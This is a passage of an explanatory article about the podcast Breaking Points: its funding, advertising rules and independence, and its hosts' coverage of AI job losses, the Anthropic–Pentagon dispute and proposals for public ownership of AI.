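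Breaking Points also depends on larger companies to reach people. YouTube carries the video, and iHeartPodcasts, part of the radio company iHeartMedia, publishes the audio, according to Podnews' *Breaking Points with Krystal and Saagar*. On its members' page, the show says it has no "soulless billionaires or corporations" backing its production. That is fair if it means no corporation owns the show or pays for the studio. But a change in YouTube's recommendations or iHeart's terms could cost Ball and Enjeti a lot of money, and they would have little say in it.

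### New hosts and a larger audience

The Hill at first replaced Ball and Enjeti with Ryan Grim, a progressive reporter for The Intercept, and Emily Jashinsky, an editor at the conservative magazine The Federalist. In September 2022 Grim and Jashinsky also left for *Breaking Points*, where they hosted a weekly edition, *Counter Points*, and filled in when Ball or Enjeti was away.

Grim and Jashinsky are also a left-right pair, and viewers who had subscribed for Ball and Enjeti accepted them as part of the same programme, which showed that the format could work without its founders. By 2026 the Wednesday show had dropped the *Counter Points* name. Ball and Enjeti usually host on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. On Fridays the hosts talk more informally from home, and since 2025 Griffin Davis, a producer, has moderated. Ball also has a weekly conversation podcast, *Krystal Kyle & Friends*, with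 her husband, the commentator Kyle Kulinski, as Citarella mentions when introducing an interview with her.

The *Breaking Points* YouTube channel had about 2 million subscribers by 2026. That March, the show ranked 16th among podcasts on YouTube in the United States but only 72nd on Spotify.

The same month, *Breaking Points* won Best Political podcast at the iHeartPodcast Awards (iHeartMedia, 2026). The other nominees were *Pod Save America*, *The Bulwark Podcast*, *Hacks on Tap* and *The Ben Shapiro Show* (iHeart, 2026). iHeart distributes *Breaking Points*, so the award is not entirely independent, but that connection did not guarantee a win the year before, when the show lost in the same category to Megyn Kelly's (Kelly, 2025, *‘Thank You’*).

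### How independent is independent media?

Ball has become less confident that leaving a corporation makes a journalist independent. When Robinson asked her about independent media after the 2024 election, she said, "I need to stop calling it that." She said that much of it had copied the mainstream media's worst habits and sometimes made them worse.

Her first worry was advertising. She and Enjeti have a rule against reading advertisements aloud or talking to corporate advertisers. She pointed out that many podcasters read commercials themselves, whereas a cable news anchor may not even know that a drug company's commercial is coming next. In this respect, cable news can separate its presenters from advertisers more than a podcast does. The automated advertisements on *Breaking Points* comply with her rule because the hosts do not negotiate with anyone. However, these advertisements bring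 in more money when more people watch, so the show still has a financial incentive to do whatever attracts viewers.

The rule also allows the show to promote its partners. After the 2024 election, Breaking Points used its members' page to offer subscribers half-price membership of The Lever, an investigative news site it described as a key partner. The Lever's founder, David Sirota, had been a guest on the show that week. The Lever is funded by its readers and is hardly the kind of advertiser Ball had in mind, but viewers might reasonably wonder how critically the hosts would treat its reporting.

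Ball was scathing about access journalism, in which interviewers go easy on powerful people so that they will come back. She called Trump's 2024 interviews with podcasters "uniformly embarrassing" and thought Harris's appearance on *Call Her Daddy* was no better. She would rather have seen George Stephanopoulos or Anderson Cooper ask the questions. She said candidates avoided shows like hers because they expected difficult questions.

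Subscriptions help with this problem, since a show that can pay its bills without famous guests has less reason to flatter them. Ball cited Ro Khanna, a progressive Democratic congressman from California, as a politician who comes on anyway. She said that he kept returning for tough interviews and that the whole audience respected him for it, including people who disagreed with him. But Khanna agrees with her on many issues, so he takes less of a risk than most politicians would.

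Subscriptions do much less to prevent audience capture, the pull on a commentator to say what loyal followers want to hear, and may make it worse. A subscriber may cancel over a host's opinion of Gaza or immigration that an advertiser may not care about. Ball acknowledged that a direct connection with the audience was a "double-edged sword". She said too many creators end up telling their followers what they want to hear, and named Russell Brand as one who had begun chasing clicks.

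*Breaking Points* has some protection from audience pressure because its viewers disagree with one another. If half the subscribers dislike what Ball says about a subject, she cannot please everyone by changing her mind. Ball told Robinson that plenty of viewers were closer to Enjeti's views than to hers, and Robinson remarked that it was unusual for a host's own commenters to argue with her. Fortune (2024) listed the show among programmes with hosts from both sides that might counter echo chambers.

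But the two halves of the audience do have things in common, and a show can end up catering to those. Attacks on the media, big corporations and party leaders please nearly everyone who subscribes to *Breaking Points*, while a monologue on immigration is bound to annoy many of them. This gives the hosts a commercial reason to stay on the subjects where they agree, as Robinson had complained they did in their book.

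The hosts do not always give in to pressure from subscribers. In January 2026, a member accused Ball and Grim on the members' page of ignoring a video of an immigration operation in Minneapolis because it did not suit their "narrative". One angry post is weak evidence of what subscribers in general think, but it shows the hosts taking a side on immigration in front of people who pay them and disagree. Ball told Robinson that she mostly doesn't look at the comments, which probably makes them easier to ignore, though she would still notice if enough people stopped paying.

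## How AI became a regular subject of the show

Andrew Yang, one of the outsiders *Rising* had covered favorably in the 2020 primaries, built his campaign on the warning that automation would destroy millions of jobs. He proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month. Yang worried a lot about truck drivers, shop assistants and factory workers. When *Breaking Points* covered artificial intelligence (AI) five years later, many of the workers at risk had office jobs.

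OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the autumn of 2025 the show was covering more than one kind of AI story. In the Breaking Points episode *Iran Warns Of Israeli Attack, Data Centers Spike Electricity Cost* (25 September 2025), Ball and Ryan Grim covered the effect on electricity prices of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. They also discussed the danger of an AI takeover, and the episode page links to Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues roughly what its title says. Electricity bills are a more usual subject for populists than extinction, because they set households against a company, while extinction would be just as bad for billionaires as for everyone else.

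### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a much starker warning than Yang had, saying that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which reports the interview, describes a possible scenario in which companies stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and then replace their existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. In this scenario, the public doesn't realise what is happening until it is too late.

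Amodei had spent that day on stage promoting his company's models, and a warning that AI can replace workers is also an advertisement to employers. But he also proposed a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models and redistribute it. He admitted that this was not in his economic interest, and he could have left it out if he only wanted to sell software.

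Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a leading voice of the populist right, told Axios that AI job loss would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. *Breaking Points* discussed Amodei's warning in a segment in late January 2026.

### Block cuts 40% of its staff

Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, cut about 40% of its workforce in a single day in February 2026, and its share price rose sharply. Ball, Grim and the producer Griffin Davis discussed the cut on 27 February, without Enjeti, in Breaking Points' *Zohran Flawless Trump Victory, 1st AI Mass Layoff, Anthropic DEFIES Hegseth* (2026). Grim put the workforce at about 10,000. Ball explained that Dorsey expected AI to take these jobs anyway and had chosen to cut them all at once instead of a few at a time. Each departing worker would get 20 weeks' pay, plus a week for every year at the company.

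Ball cared most about the share price. "The stock market loves when you lay off workers," she said. She admitted knowing almost nothing about Block beyond what she had read on Twitter the day before. She also mentioned the main objection, that Dorsey had hired too many people during the pandemic and was using AI as an excuse to get rid of them. Dorsey denied it. Ball thought the dispute was "kind of irrelevant", because the rise in share price would tempt other companies to cut jobs either way.

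She then said that, though she hated making the argument, slow job losses worried her more than sudden ones. If the jobs went gradually, she argued, people would tell the unemployed to work harder or get another degree, and politicians would have little reason to act. If millions of jobs went at once, nobody could blame the workers, and a coalition might form to write a new social contract.

The pandemic partly supports her view. In an interview for Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards recalls that half of all leisure and hospitality workers lost their jobs within three weeks in 2020. Congress responded with stimulus cheques, eviction protection and hurried repairs to unemployment insurance. But the unemployment system Edwards describes still excludes many workers and usually stops paying after six months. The shock led to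 a lot of help but very little of the lasting change Ball hopes for.

### Does AI explain the layoffs?

Edwards doubts that anyone, including the companies announcing the cuts, can say how many recent layoffs AI has caused. An employer may have overhired, feel nervous about the economy and hope that AI will let it manage with fewer staff, all at once. She says it then attributes the layoffs to AI in the press release because shareholders reward that explanation most.

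Edwards and Ball both think investors reward AI layoffs. If that is right, executives have a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. So although Block's share price is good evidence of the temptation Ball described, it does little to show that AI had replaced 4,000 people. The true cause also matters more than she allowed, because if the software cannot do the work, companies that copy Block will have to start hiring again and the wave of layoffs will end.

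National figures also leave AI's role in layoffs uncertain. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, the worst October in over two decades, with about 50,000 attributed to AI. It adds that it is too soon to tell how much AI is to blame, whatever companies say in public. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution and three researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no "jobs apocalypse" in the wider labour market, though the title of their study includes the words "for now" (Brookings, 2025).

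The best reply to the doubters is that layoffs are the wrong measure, because Amodei's scenario begins with companies not creating jobs, which would hurt young people first. Orrell, in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, cites Stanford researchers who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but no similar drop among more experienced workers in the same occupations. Casey Newton, who interviewed Edwards for Platformer, put two other findings to her. The Dallas Fed found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1% since late 2022, mainly because employers were not creating entry-level jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that employment fell by 0.2% across 18 exposed occupations and rose by 0.8% elsewhere.

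Edwards called the Bureau's figures "illustrative, but not definitive". The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and the labour market peaked about three months later. When jobs are scarce, employers can ask for experience that a new graduate doesn't have. She thinks this explains almost everything that has happened to young workers, and that AI may be part of the explanation for some of them.

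A weak job market would hurt young people in most kinds of work, so the Stanford result is harder for Edwards to explain if the damage is worst where AI is most useful. But many of the jobs exposed to AI are at technology companies, which depend on investment and suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. AI and the weak market are probably both contributing. Edwards believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others.

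On 27 February, Ball said there was "simply no doubt" that tools such as Claude Code, which writes software, would cause significant disruption, but she did not say how quickly or in which fields. Clara Shih, a former Meta executive, goes further in Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, predicting that AI will soon displace entry-level and other junior jobs. The employment figures are compatible with Shih's prediction, but they don't yet show the mass layoffs that Ball expects as other companies copy Block.

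### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In the same Breaking Points episode, Ball defended the AI company Anthropic. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which was already using its model Claude in classified systems. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had given the company until the day of the episode to drop both conditions.

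The Pentagon was threatening either to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make a company produce what national security requires, or to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop other Pentagon contractors from using Claude. Ball repeated Amodei's point that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

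Ball explained why Anthropic thought the Pentagon's offer to promise to do nothing unlawful was not enough. The government can legally collect a great deal of scattered information about people, and AI can assemble it into something close to constant surveillance. She thought this clearly violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, even if no statute yet forbade it.

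Davis asked whether Anthropic was just protecting its brand. Grim replied that safety was central to the brand and that the company had recently dropped one of its main safety commitments, but he thought Amodei had been consistent enough to deserve some credit. Ball thought the refusal could make Anthropic lose the race to build the most powerful AI, so it was hard to explain as a way of making money. She called the company's view that it was the only developer with any principles "kind of fair".

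This was generous, although Ball pointed out that Anthropic was willing to take military money and work with Palantir, a surveillance and defence contractor. A costly refusal can still be good for business if it attracts customers and engineers who dislike Hegseth. Anthropic also wants to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before its rivals do. Anyone who takes Soares's book seriously would be alarmed by that, whichever company got there first.

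Ball seems to take at least part of the danger seriously. She said she was persuaded that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, already existed. She hoped superintelligence would not arrive before the next presidential election, because the left needed time to work out a policy.

The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation, as Ball had expected, and Anthropic challenged it in court. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk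 Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

### Can capitalism survive AI?

By May 2026 the show was treating AI as an issue for the whole economy. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed AI and the concentration of wealth on 12 May, in Breaking Points' *Bibi Blames Social Media For Anti-Israel Criticism* (2026). Two days later, Ball and Enjeti interviewed Zach Exley, a former Bernie Sanders adviser who had founded the think tank New Consensus. Ball told viewers that Exley had also co-founded the campaign group Justice Democrats with her husband, Kyle Kulinski.

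In Breaking Points' *JD Gaslights On Trump Not Caring About US Finances* (2026), Exley said that an AI agent costing $100 a month did the work of a team of ten on his software projects but could not click the submit button on a website. He thought that such problems, including poor memory and limited access to a screen, were mundane and that thousands of developers would soon solve them. He expected that AI would then be able to do any job that people had done from home during the pandemic.

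Exley next argues that laid-off workers will have less to spend, so companies will sell less and lay off more workers, which he calls a "demand doom loop". Governments have stopped such spirals since the Second World War by giving people money until companies invented new products and hired people to make them. Exley thinks the hiring won't happen this time, because AI will do the new jobs too. He compares workers to horses, which people stopped using for transport once engines could do everything horses could.

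Ball said she would play devil's advocate and asked why this was not just a sales pitch. She pointed out that AI companies need to claim they can replace all labour, because otherwise nobody could justify their valuations. Exley answered mainly from his own experience with the software.

Ball's better question was whether capitalism might not need most people as customers, since the wealthy already account for so much spending. Exley replied that the top 20% do more than half of the consuming and would be the first to lose their jobs. That reply applies to lawyers and consultants, but not to people who live on what they own, who would be the ones collecting the profits.

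Edwards rejects the prediction of a permanently unemployed class, an idea she blames on AI founders. She told Platformer that too few jobs are exposed to AI, in a workforce of 170 million, to create such a class. The average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months, and the economy recovered even from 2020. This evidence is about technologies that left people other work to do. If Exley is right that AI will also do the replacement jobs, past recoveries are a poor guide, and neither Edwards nor Exley can settle that question by pointing to history.

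Even then, the loop would be easier to escape than Exley says. A government could tax the owners of the machines and keep paying everybody else, so companies would still have customers. That would be a very different economy, and the owners would fight it, but the obstacle would be political.

Exley wants the government to let AI companies fail rather than bail them out, and to buy their data centres cheaply. He assured Enjeti that this was not expropriation, and Enjeti said he didn't know why Exley thought he would be opposed. At the end, Enjeti called the argument "very provocative" and said he needed to think about it more. Ball urged viewers to read Exley's report and said that hardly anyone else had worked out what to do beyond disliking the oligarchs.

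### Bubble or revolution

Many people on the left think AI is mostly hype, including Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic who came on the show to discuss his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In his terms, a centaur is a person who uses a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person directed by one, such as an Amazon warehouse worker racing to keep up with an automated system. In the argument that followed, summarised in Video Highlight's *Krystal & Ryan SPAR Over AI Hype w "Enshitification" Author*, Doctorow said the industry had spent $1.4 trillion and was bringing in only $50 billion in revenue. He thought investors were paying for the story that AI would replace workers, whether or not it could.

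Doctorow also said that AI models make statistical guesses and do not reason. When the discussion turned to an OpenAI model that had solved a long-standing mathematical problem, he played this down as another case of mathematicians using computers. But an employer deciding whether to replace someone will care about the results, whether or not the process counts as reasoning. Doctorow's point about reverse centaurs still holds, because a very capable machine can make someone's job miserable.

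On 8 June, after a sharp fall in chip shares, Ball said in Breaking Points' *Chips Stocks Hammered, Trump Floats Gov Stake In AI Companies* (2026) that AI was "both a bubble" and "extraordinarily transformational", like the internet in 1999. She said that spending on data centres had passed all public infrastructure spending in the country, so a crash would be enormous. She also thought AI might end up like a utility, cheap and available everywhere, without making the American companies rich. Citing Exley, she said most start-ups were already using DeepSeek, a much cheaper Chinese model.

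Enjeti was less sure, saying, "I go back and forth." He had read that people inside some companies hardly used AI, but also that one company had spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's services in a month. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning billions despite DeepSeek, which suggested that customers would pay for better technology. His argument was better supported than Ball's, since she had offered no figures for the start-ups. But he shared her fear of a crash, and said a big enough fall in chip shares would push the country into recession.

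### What the hosts want done

The guest on 8 June was Jeff Stein, an economics reporter who had revealed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was offering the Trump administration a stake in the company. Stein distinguished this from a plan by Sanders, who wanted to take at least half of each big AI company and share the gains with all citizens through a public fund. The administration's stake might be 5% or 10%, and private owners would stay in control. Ball called the distinction very important.

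Enjeti suspected that OpenAI wanted to become too big to fail. He thought that a government with shares in American AI companies might do anything to protect them, perhaps even ban cheaper Chinese models. His objection could also apply to Sanders's fund, since a government that owned half of OpenAI would have even more to lose from competition. The fund would also raise little money if AI becomes a cheap utility, as Ball forecast, because the profits would go to the companies that use AI rather than those that make it.

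Ball's own remedies are less specific. On 27 February she called for "small d democratic control" over AI to stop a few capitalists from keeping the benefits. Grim suggested starting with Medicare for All, which would give everyone public health insurance whether or not they had a job. Ball accused the Trump administration of offering people only surveillance and a "casino economy" of sports bets and crypto coins. She could imagine a Bannon-style populist right building a safety net for the Americans it favoured, but said the administration was not even bothering to.

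In the meantime, she wanted to slow AI down by resisting data centres. She told Exley that people had chosen to fight data centres because that was the one place where they might have some control. On the same show, she cited a poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data centre near them. Enjeti brought up Lake Tahoe, where a utility planned to stop supplying nearly 50,000 customers and send the power to data centres instead. He asked how citizens could have no say in it. Exley supported the local campaigns but called them "kind of a distraction", because he expected people to be running powerful AI on their phones within a few years.

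The two hosts agree most on data centres and schools. Enjeti wants paper homework back and said that AI lessons in public schools would drive him to private education, which he dislikes on principle. Ball also opposed AI lessons, though she blamed falling test scores more on children's general screen use than on school laptops.

Ball and Enjeti differ more over whom to trust to fix the problem, and party politics makes it easier for Ball to win support for her side. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats can add AI to their existing case against big corporations, whereas Republicans hold power and have allied themselves with technology executives. Ball can attack the companies and the president together. Enjeti also criticises both, but a populist-right campaign against AI would have to start by arguing with others in its own coalition.
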